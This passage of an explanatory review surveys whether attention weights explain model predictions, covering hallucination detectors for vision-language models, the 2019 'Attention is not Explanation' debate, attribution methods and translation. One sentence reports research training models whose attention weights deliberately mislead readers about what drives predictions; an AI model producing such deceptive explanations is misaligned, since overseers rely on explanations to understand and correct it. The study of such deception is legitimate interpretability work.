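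Despite these gains, the captions may not have improved overall. In the Flickr30k model with the largest gain, CIDEr fell from 53.3 to 52.2. Precision also doesn't count objects that a caption leaves out, so a model can raise it by naming common objects less often. The comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether weights from LRP work better than those from another attribution method.

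### Detecting hallucinations from attention in multimodal models

Multimodal language models write longer descriptions, so they have more chances to name something that isn't there. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) asked several models to describe COCO photographs in detail. The older LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated an object in 51.6% of its descriptions and the newer Qwen3-VL in 24.8%.

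Recent detectors for these models have much higher reported AUCs than Sun and colleagues found. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, started from the same idea, that a word is suspect if it depends on the earlier words and not on the image. They first tested this by ablation. They kept the text fixed, replaced the photograph with a series of others, and compared the word's average logit for the replacements with its logit for the real photograph. They also tried two simpler signals, the total attention weight on the image and the total on the words the model had already written. The table shows averages over three models and two sets of photographs.

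| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Change in the word's logit when the image changes | 0.822 |
| Attention to the image | 0.803 |
| Attention to the earlier words | 0.850 |

The image-swapping test measures how changing the image affects the word, and its AUC suggests that many hallucinated words depend less on the image. Unlike the attention signals, it requires an extra run of the model for each replacement photograph. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues conclude that heavy attention to the earlier words shows that the model is working unreliably and effectively ignoring the image.

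### Word position as a simpler explanation

Attention to earlier words could predict hallucination simply because it reflects a word's position in the description. Attention weights sum to one, so the share on earlier words tends to grow as the text gets longer. If a model spread its attention evenly over 600 input tokens and everything written so far, the written tokens would receive 3% of the weight after 20 tokens and 14% after 100. Hallucinated objects also tend to come late, so a detector could do well just by measuring how far into the description a word is.

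Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on six models. A word's position alone predicted hallucinations with an average AUC of 0.797, or 0.805 when the position was divided by the length of the description. Attention to the image scored 0.813 and attention to the earlier words 0.812, so the advantage that attention to the earlier words had in Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' tests disappeared. Attention had a clearer lead over position in some newer models, such as Qwen3-VL, where attention to the image scored 0.793 and position 0.739.

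Chen and colleagues edited the text to test whether the detectors rely on position, since similar accuracy alone does not prove it. When they deleted all the sentences before an object word, which moved the word earlier, the detectors rated it as less likely to be hallucinated. As a control, they replaced those sentences with uninformative ones, which removed most of the content but kept the word near its original position. From the difference, they estimate that position accounts for 93% of the change in the score based on image attention and 98% of the change in the one based on attention to earlier words.

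Chen and colleagues then gave LLaVA-1.5-13B a blank grey image with the original description. A detector that used evidence from the photograph should have dropped to chance, but the two attention detectors performed almost as well as before. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations came earlier in the text and both detectors fell to near chance. The older test by Sun and colleagues did not compare its signals with word position, so position may also account for some of the small differences they found.

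Zohrabi and colleagues show how position can even reverse the apparent relation between attention and hallucination. In LLaVA-1.5, attention to the image falls as the description goes on. At most positions, hallucinated words received as much image attention as correct ones or more, yet their overall average was lower because more of them came late. Invented figures show how this can happen:

| | Early words | Late words | Share that come early | Overall average |
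|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Repetition has a similar effect, because models repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in image attention largely disappeared.

Their detector, HaloProbe, therefore uses position and repetition explicitly, along with the attention weights of individual heads and the model's confidence. They trained the part that uses these internal signals on data in which position and repetition could not predict the answer. HaloProbe reached an AUC of 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5, against 0.902 for an earlier detector based on image attention, although each figure comes from a different sample of COCO photographs. When the researchers used HaloProbe to remove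 or avoid hallucinated objects, an average of 19.4% of descriptions still contained at least one. This rose to 22.0% without the detailed attention weights and to 36.1% without position and repetition. The attention weights of individual heads therefore added some information, but much less than position and repetition, which can be found from the text alone.

Other 2026 papers also move away from measuring total attention to the image. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a confident hallucination in which attention to the image peaked at the layer that produced the wrong token. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that attention is scattered over the image for hallucinated words and concentrated for correct ones. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) combines changes in attention between layers with the probability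 of the answer before and after masking, which adds a direct measure of effect.

The frisbee problem remains in these newer models. Chen and colleagues divided hallucinations by whether the model still predicted the same word when a blank image replaced the photograph. If it did, the word probably came from the text. For these hallucinations, detectors that use the model's internal signals clearly outperformed those that use only its output probabilities. The internal signals had no consistent advantage for hallucinations that depended on the photograph. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, word position alone gave an AUC of 0.83. Adding all seven detectors raised it to 0.89, and the output probabilities contributed part of that gain.

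## "Attention is not Explanation": the 2019 experiments and the replies

*Show, Attend and Tell* was one of many papers that presented attention weights as a way to interpret a model. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested that idea mainly on text classifiers. A classifier makes only one decision per text, so a researcher can delete a word or change a weight and see how much the output changes.

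Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise the new weights would explain it equally well. They found that neither expectation held consistently for recurrent models.

Their main model reads a text with a bidirectional LSTM, which runs through the words in both directions and produces one state $h_t$ per word. The model turns the states into attention weights $\alpha_t$ with a softmax, adds up the states in those proportions, and applies a final layer $\theta$:

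$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

With two labels, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also built a word-by-word model, in which each $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, so the output is based on a weighted average of separate words. They used seven classification datasets, including film reviews, newsgroup posts and hospital records, as well as datasets for question answering and sentence pairs.

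### Agreement with gradients and word deletion

For every word, they computed a gradient score and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They ranked the words by each of these scores and compared each ranking with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows the average τ, with ranges where the two classes differ.

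| Dataset | Recurrent model, gradients | Recurrent model, deletion | Word-by-word model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
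| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.1 means 55%, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so random differences among unimportant words can lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion. On average, τ between those two measures was over 0.2 higher than τ between either of them and attention.

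*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation instead, which gives more influence to words with large scores. The researchers found a correlation of 0.72 between attention and gradients for an ordinary LSTM on 20 Newsgroups. They trained their own models, so the difference may not come entirely from the measure. Still, the result suggests attention and gradients can agree on the few most important words and disagree about the rest, a possibility Jain and Wallace left open.

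Part of the higher agreement in the word-by-word model comes from how "Attention is not Explanation" computed the gradients. It held the attention weights fixed, as Sun and colleagues did in their version of LRP. In a model that processes each word separately, the gradient for a word then contains that word's attention weight as a factor. Deletion does not hold the weights fixed, but τ was still about 0.375 higher on average for the word-by-word model than for the recurrent one.

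### Changing the weights after training

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. They recorded the median change in the output for each text. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received a large weight.

Jain and Wallace then searched for substitute weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. One example is a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model scored it 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the original weights highlighted "waste". A substitute set highlighted "was" and produced the same score. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

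"Attention is not Explanation" measured the difference between two sets of attention weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. For many texts, it found substitute weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to that maximum.

But changes in probability can understate changes inside the model. Shuffling the weights for the "waste" review changed the output by a median of 0.006. Near a probability of 0.01, a change of that size corresponds to moving the sigmoid's input from about −4.6 to −4.1. The same half-point move from zero would change the probability by 0.12.

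The hospital records for diabetes were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records indicate diabetes almost by themselves, so the predicted probability falls if those words lose their weight.

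### Why recurrence matters

A recurrent network passes information from word to word, so the state at each position also contains information about neighbouring words. This can make the attention weights almost irrelevant to the output, as an invented example shows. A model reads "wonderful film" and represents each word by two numbers. The final layer subtracts the second number from the first and applies the sigmoid. The last two columns give the probability that the review is positive, before and after swapping the attention weights.

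| Model | State for "wonderful" | State for "film" | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | (3.0, 1.0) | (2.9, 1.1) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Word by word | (3.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.86 | 0.55 |

In the recurrent model, the state for "film" already contains most of the information from "wonderful", so swapping the two words' attention weights hardly changes the prediction. In the word-by-word model, the same swap removes most of the evidence for a positive review.

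The recurrent model still depends on the word "wonderful", and deleting it would change both states. The swap shows only that it makes little difference which of the two states the model reads. A heatmap that puts the second state's weight on the word "film" is misleading because the evidence in that state came from "wonderful".

Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the states in a trained LSTM are to one another. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text, so it is 1 if all the states point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

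They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity, which reduced it by 71% to 93%. Accuracy stayed within about 8% (relative) of the ordinary model's. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output substantially, and the weights' correlation with gradients rose on most datasets, for example from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews. This is good evidence that similar hidden states caused much of the insensitivity Jain and Wallace found. It also means their result depends on the encoder and is not a general property of attention.

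Xu and colleagues' captioning model falls between the two kinds of encoder. Its grid vectors encode overlapping parts of the image, but none encodes the whole image the way a recurrent state can encode a whole text.

### Removing states from the attention layer

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights show how important the states are to the layers after the attention step. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classification layer again. The states stayed the same, so the test does not depend on how well a state represents its own word.

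In one set of models that Serrano and Smith tested, the final attention layer combined sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. They also tried removing a random sentence instead. When only one of the two removals changed the class, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights contained some information about importance. Many predictions may have stayed the same partly because documents repeat information. In a question about sport, for example, several sentences can each be enough to identify the topic.

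Because items may repeat the same information, the researchers removed them in ranked order until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision score with respect to each weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. *Align before Fuse* uses the same kind of product to relate cross-attention maps to a target score.

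Attention usually did better than random order but often worse than either gradient ranking. In each of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered texts where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. One likely reason is that the gradient, unlike attention weights, is calculated for the chosen class's score.

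Here too, the number of removals needed to change a decision depended on the encoder. In models with a single recurrent attention layer over all the words, the decision often did not change until most of the words were removed. Convolutional encoders, in which each state covers only a few neighbouring words, needed fewer removals. Models without an encoder needed fewer still, and in those models ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient still often needed fewer removals than ranking by attention alone.

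### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from substitute weights. Their first objection is that a model computes attention weights from its states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so a researcher cannot freely replace the weights after training. Jain and Wallace's substitutes did not come from any trained model.

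They also had a lot of freedom in their search, because they looked for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the final layer reduces their weighted states to a single number, so many combinations of weights can produce nearly the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a convincing alternative would be a complete model that makes the same predictions as the original but computes different weights from it for every text.

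They also argue that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. If a review contains both "waste" and "boring", and either word is enough for a negative prediction, two heatmaps could each highlight real evidence. This argument is weaker for a heatmap that highlights "was". The state for "was" may well contain evidence from "waste", but a reader who sees only the highlighted word would not know that.

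Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets:

1. They fixed the attention weights to be uniform and retrained the model, to see whether it needed attention at all.
2. They trained the same model from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights normally vary.
3. They took the weights from a trained LSTM and used them, frozen, in a word-by-word model.
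4. They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights.

In the fourth test, model $a$ learns to imitate an ordinary model $b$ by minimising

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between their predictions, and the second rewards differences between their weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the weights differ. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are 1 for perfect classification. The "different weights" come from models trained with $\lambda = 0.001$.

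| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, trained to have different weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
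| Word by word, weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, the "different weights" | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

### What the four tests found

Uniform weights barely reduced performance on SST or on the two news datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, F1 fell from 0.942 to 0.934. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that a task on which the model does not need attention cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything, and they dropped both news datasets from the later tests. Jain and Wallace found their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, so those results should count for less than the ones for hospital records.

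The random starting points gave similar weights on SST but very different ones on diabetes records without the diagnosis, so finding very different substitute weights for those records is less surprising. But the variation is also a problem for using the weights as an explanation. If retraining the same model on the same data can produce a different heatmap, the heatmap may be a poor guide to the evidence in the text. It could still be faithful if each model relied on different words.

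On all four datasets, the word-by-word model did better with frozen weights from the ordinary LSTM than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights evidently contain information about which words help to predict the label, but this does not establish that the LSTM based its own predictions on those words.

The fourth test gives Jain and Wallace some support. On IMDb, the second model's attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69, but its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 was 0.905. The objection to substituting weights by hand does not apply here, because this was a complete trained model. On Diabetes, it was harder to change the weights without losing performance. A divergence of 0.409 left F1 unchanged at 0.775, but a divergence of 0.646 reduced it to 0.690.

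Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results partly support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think Jain and Wallace's method of searching separately for each text considerably exaggerates the effect. In one IMDb review, that search put all the weight on a single word, while the alternative Wiegreffe and Pinter trained still spread it over several.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that the alternative weights usually worked badly in the word-by-word model, and did worse than uniform weights on SST and IMDb. They take this as evidence that the original weights capture something meaningful that the alternatives lack. But the second LSTM made good predictions with the alternative weights, so it may have moved the evidence into the states of other words, where a word-by-word model has no access to it. The alternative weights would then accurately show which states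 the second LSTM used, even though they would be a poor guide to the words.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed how to train models whose attention weights mislead readers about which words the predictions depend on.

### Using attribution instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why researchers are trying to defend attention as an explanation. They observe that the goal is usually to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, and that the intended user is usually a model developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a convincing one. Gradients, relevance propagation and ablation were designed for that purpose. They usually cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle, after information from different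 words may already have mixed. Researchers often judge attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why they do not use the gradients instead.

Attention weights require no extra computation, but a gradient needs only one extra backward pass. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attribution can be unreliable. Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, some attribution methods give unintuitive results, and a list of scores for single words cannot fully explain how a complicated model combined them. They also note that attention could serve other goals, and that findings from text classifiers may not carry over to tasks such as translation, where attention matters more.

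Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared the methods mathematically. They studied a classifier with one attention layer and no recurrence, in which all the quantities have exact formulas. A matrix $W_v$ turns each word's vector $e_t$ into a value vector $v_t$, another matrix $W_k$ turns it into a key, $q$ is the query, and $W_\ell$ is the final layer. With a single attention head, the gradient for a word is

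$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^\top q$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the keys. The first term is the effect of changing the word's value vector while its attention weight stays the same. The second is the effect of changing the attention weights. Both contain $\alpha_t$, which explains why gradients and attention can correlate in simple models. But the gradient also depends on the value vectors and the final layer, which the attention weight leaves out.

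They derived a similar formula for LIME, an ablation method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For a long text in which each word appears once, and again with one head, the score of the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_t^{\varnothing} v_t^{\varnothing}\big)$$

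where $\varnothing$ marks the placeholder's weight and value vector at the same position. LIME therefore compares what the word adds to the output with what the placeholder would have added. If the placeholder adds nothing, a word with a weight of 0.3 and a final-layer score $W_\ell v_t$ of −2 gets a LIME score of −0.9. An attention heatmap would show only the 0.3, with no sign that the word counted against the positive class. If $W_\ell v_t$ is zero, the word adds nothing to the output, however large its weight.

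In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, a sentiment model reads a review containing the words "questionable" and "popular". All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input marked it as negative. Attention was the only method to rank "popular" highest. The formulas apply to a single-layer model, and the researchers warn that the relation between gradients and attention may not hold in deeper models.

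### Newer evidence for and against attention

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why attention can work well in simple classifiers. It proves that training a one-layer model without recurrence leads the softmax to select the words that predict the label. Experiments on IMDb and Yelp reviews showed similar behaviour. The proof fits the earlier results for models without an encoder, and it also depends on each vector standing for a single word.

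Larger models still show clear mismatches. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) tested a transformer on a number-theory task in which each input position corresponds to a whole number. It used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity and measures the effect on its output. Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention. Position 11 was one of the two positions with the most attention but was not in the top ten by effect. The attention weights did correctly reflect the importance of prime-numbered positions as a group.

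Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to get more reliable information from the weights of language models. A plain average over attention heads treats them all as equally informative. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and scores a part $s$ of the input as

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

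where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the generated text gives to $s$ in that head. To learn the coefficients, they masked random halves of the input and recorded how the probability of the generated sentence changed. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, the method can explain a new answer without any further ablation.

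AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that run many ablations for every new answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. The weights of individual heads therefore contain useful information about importance, but researchers had to use ablation to find out which heads to rely on. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, using attention to each image region to predict the effect of blocking the model's attention to it.

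### Which definition of explanation

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, and by that standard their warning holds for recurrent classifiers. The correlations, Serrano and Smith's removals and the trained alternative on IMDb all support the warning. The shuffling test is weak evidence on its own, because similar states can produce the same result. Attention is a better guide when each vector represents a single word, though it still doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

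The title *Attention is not Explanation* is too broad if an explanation can describe just one part of a model. Attention weights are the exact proportions in which the model mixed its states at each step. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this partial transparency, and no experiment in the debate contradicts it. But it is a mistake to treat the weight on a state as the importance of the word at the same position.

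Wiegreffe and Pinter also discuss a looser definition, under which an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision. Under this definition, finding substitute weights does not refute the original ones, because a decision can have more than one plausible account. Jain and Wallace did not test whether people find attention weights plausible, and Mohankumar and colleagues give one reason to doubt that they do. In their ordinary LSTM for Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. After they trained the states to be less similar, that share fell to 3.1%, which made the weights look more sensible. The same change also made the weights matter more to the predictions.

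## Translation: attention weights when the output is a sentence

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute read one text and make one decision. A translation system computes a new set of attention weights for every word it produces, so the conclusions about classifiers may not apply to it. Translation is also where researchers first displayed attention weights to inspect a model. As Bastings and Filippova recount, the weights pictured in the paper on a 2015 translation system often matched words with their translations.

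Suppose a system puts most of its weight on the German "Hund" while writing "dog". People use such a weight to support three different claims:

- "Hund" corresponds to "dog" in meaning.
- The model used information from the position of "Hund" to write "dog".
- The model would have written a different word if the weight had been elsewhere.

Each claim needs its own test, because evidence for one is not enough to establish the others.

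### One text or two

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argue in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that attention has a different role when a model reads only one text. They compare three ways of scoring word $i$, whose encoder state is $h_i$. In each case, a softmax turns the scores into weights.

$$\text{one text:}\quad e_i = c^\top \tanh(W h_i + b)$$

$$\text{two texts:}\quad e_i = c^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q)$$

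$$\text{translation:}\quad e_{t,i} = w^\top \tanh(W[s_t; h_i])$$

The matrices and the vectors $b$, $c$ and $w$ are learned in training and then fixed for every input. The vector $q$ is the final state of the second text, and $s_t$ is the decoder's state when it writes word $t$. A word's score depends only on its own state when there is one text, but a second text adds $q$ to the score, so the same sentence gets different weights for different questions. In translation, $s_t$ changes at every step, so the weights depend on what the model has already written.

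Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention over one text is just a gate, which scales how much of each input passes through. The standard form of a gate is $f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$, where $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. If we set $f(X) = X$ and $g(X) = c^\top \tanh(WX + b)$, and replace the sigmoid $\sigma$ with a softmax, we get the weighted states $\alpha_i h_i$. They argue that such weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

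The algebra alone does not establish that, because a gate that passes "terrible" and blocks "the" still shows which states the model used. The stronger evidence comes from experiments that replaced the learned weights.

### Uniform and shuffled weights

In separate tests, Vashishth and colleagues retrained the model with uniform attention weights, imposed uniform weights on a trained model, and shuffled a trained model's weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the first four datasets and BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, for the last two.

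| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform, retrained | Uniform, imposed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Multi30k (translating image descriptions) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| News Commentary (translation) | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

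Random weights gave almost the same results as uniform ones. After retraining, the review classifiers did almost as well without attention, but the translation models still lost a third to two-thirds of their BLEU score.

The fall in accuracy on SNLI is less informative. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In this model the classifier receives only the weighted states of the first sentence, so the second can affect the answer only through the weights. Making the weights uniform removes the second sentence's influence, and accuracy falls to about one in three, the rate expected from guessing.

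Shuffling the attention weights of BERT, a transformer, substantially reduced its accuracy even on single texts, so the number of texts only partly explains when shuffling matters. Vashishth and colleagues point out that a transformer computes each token's weights in relation to another token, so their argument about gates does not apply to it.

They also asked people to judge whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to a prediction. The two tasks were classifying film reviews and answering bAbI questions, which are about short artificial stories. For each task, annotators rated 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. With the original weights, they found the words relevant in 84% of the reviews and 98.5% of the bAbI examples. After shuffling, the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly but answered only 24% of the bAbI questions correctly.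 People therefore found the review weights plausible even though the predictions barely depended on them. The annotators did not rate any translations.

### Changing the weights for one word

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested a German-English LSTM translator by altering the attention weights for one output word, checking whether the model still produced that word, and restoring the weights before moving to the next. In one sentence, the model produced "accessible" with most of its attention on the German equivalent, "verfügbar". It produced the same word when "verfügbar" had no weight and most of the attention was on "alle" ("everyone").

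They counted function words, such as "the" and "of", separately from content words, which carry most of the meaning.

| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| Made uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three kept the word | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the largest weight kept | 71% | 83% |

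The 68% and 21% figures are lower bounds, since other substitute weights might have preserved more words. But a word counted as preserved if it remained the model's first choice, even if its probability had fallen a lot.

Moradi and colleagues explain the gap by saying that function words depend more on the text already written, and content words more on the source sentence. The last two rows of the table qualify this. Almost no function words survived without any information from the source, and the only ones that did were commas. Function words therefore seem to need some information about the source sentence, but often not from one particular position. Most content words survived when the model had only the state with the largest weight.

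Predictability also varies within each group. The translator kept 87% of its uses of "course" and 73% of its uses of "states", probably because "course" often follows "of" and "states" often follows "united". It kept 82% of its uses of "the" but only 42% of its uses of "this", a word that refers to something more specific.

These results are compatible with the sharp drop in BLEU that Vashishth and colleagues found. Function words made up 68% of Moradi and colleagues' output, so uniform weights left about 40% of all words unchanged when the rest of the sentence stayed fixed. A model that uses uniform weights throughout gets many words wrong, and each wrong word becomes part of the input for the next.

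In a follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021), the researchers trained a translation model to make its original word less probable when they altered the attention weights. They use "faithfulness" to mean the share of words that changed under all three alterations. It rose from 76% to 89% for content words and from 32% to 86% for function words, and BLEU improved slightly, from 24.9 to 25.2. However, this share measures only whether the output depends on the weights. A word can change because the new weights bring in misleading information, even if the original heatmap highlighted the wrong evidence. Training a model to concentrate its attention on fewer words made the heatmaps much sharper but left the share almost unchanged, so a sharp heatmap doesn't show that the output depends on the weights.

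### Attention and word alignment

It is easier to test whether a weight shows correspondence in meaning, because people can mark which words in a sentence and its translation belong together. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compares the attention weights of two LSTM translators with such word alignments for 508 German-English sentence pairs. The paper takes the source word with the largest weight as the model's alignment and calculates the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement. The better translator scored 0.37 and the other 0.60. GIZA++, an older statistical word-alignment program, scored 0.31.

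In the better translator, 54% of the attention fell on the aligned words. The share was 73% for numbers, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 45% for determiners such as "the". Verbs aligned with only 1.2 source words on average, compared with 1.1 for nouns, so the number of counterparts does not explain why attention was more spread out for verbs.

The model nevertheless predicted verbs better than nouns. Ghader and Monz found that, for verbs, 16% of the remaining attention fell on adverbs and negation, and 9% each on auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. An auxiliary can determine the tense of the English verb, and an object can show which sense of the German verb is meant. They conclude that attention to these words helps the model, and that training attention to match alignments would discard useful information.

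Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not remove this attention and measure the effect. English verbs may also be easier to predict from the preceding words. And 14% of the remaining attention for verbs fell on punctuation, which seems unlikely to help choose a verb. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) gives a similar example, in which "said" had nearly equal weights on the French "dit" and on a full stop.

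### Weight on the full stop

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found a use for such weights in a German-English transformer. At each step, the decoder adds the attended source information to its representation of the text so far. Leaving out a learned projection and a normalisation step, the result is

$$s_t + \sum_j \alpha_{tj} v_j$$

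The value vector $v_j$ of the end-of-sentence token was close to zero. When most of the weight is on that token, the sum is small and the prediction depends mainly on $s_t$, which represents the words already written. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times from different random starting points, and in one of the five runs the final full stop had this role instead.

One of their examples contains the phrase "ladies and gentlemen". While predicting "gentlemen", the model put a large weight on these final tokens, and a gradient measure showed a strong influence from "ladies". A heatmap that is bright at the full stop therefore means that the source sentence contributed little at that step, not that the full stop supports "gentlemen".

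The weights performed badly as alignments, with an error rate of 47.7% in the best layer. Ignoring the final tokens reduced this to 39.3%, so the next-largest weight was often on a relevant word. GIZA++ had an error rate of 21.0% in the same comparison. Bastings and Filippova also point to work in which gradient-based methods aligned words better than attention did.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also state in their title that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". This is true only in a limited sense. Together with the value vectors, the weights indicate how much the model relied on the source sentence, but the researchers did not test how changing the weights affects the output. Their detailed analysis covers one sentence, and the counts for the whole test set only partly fit a division between function and content words. Prepositions and similar words put most of their attention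 on the final tokens in 49.1% of cases, but determiners did so in only 9.4%, less often than nouns (24%). Some of the noun cases may be later pieces of split words, which the model can complete from the earlier pieces.

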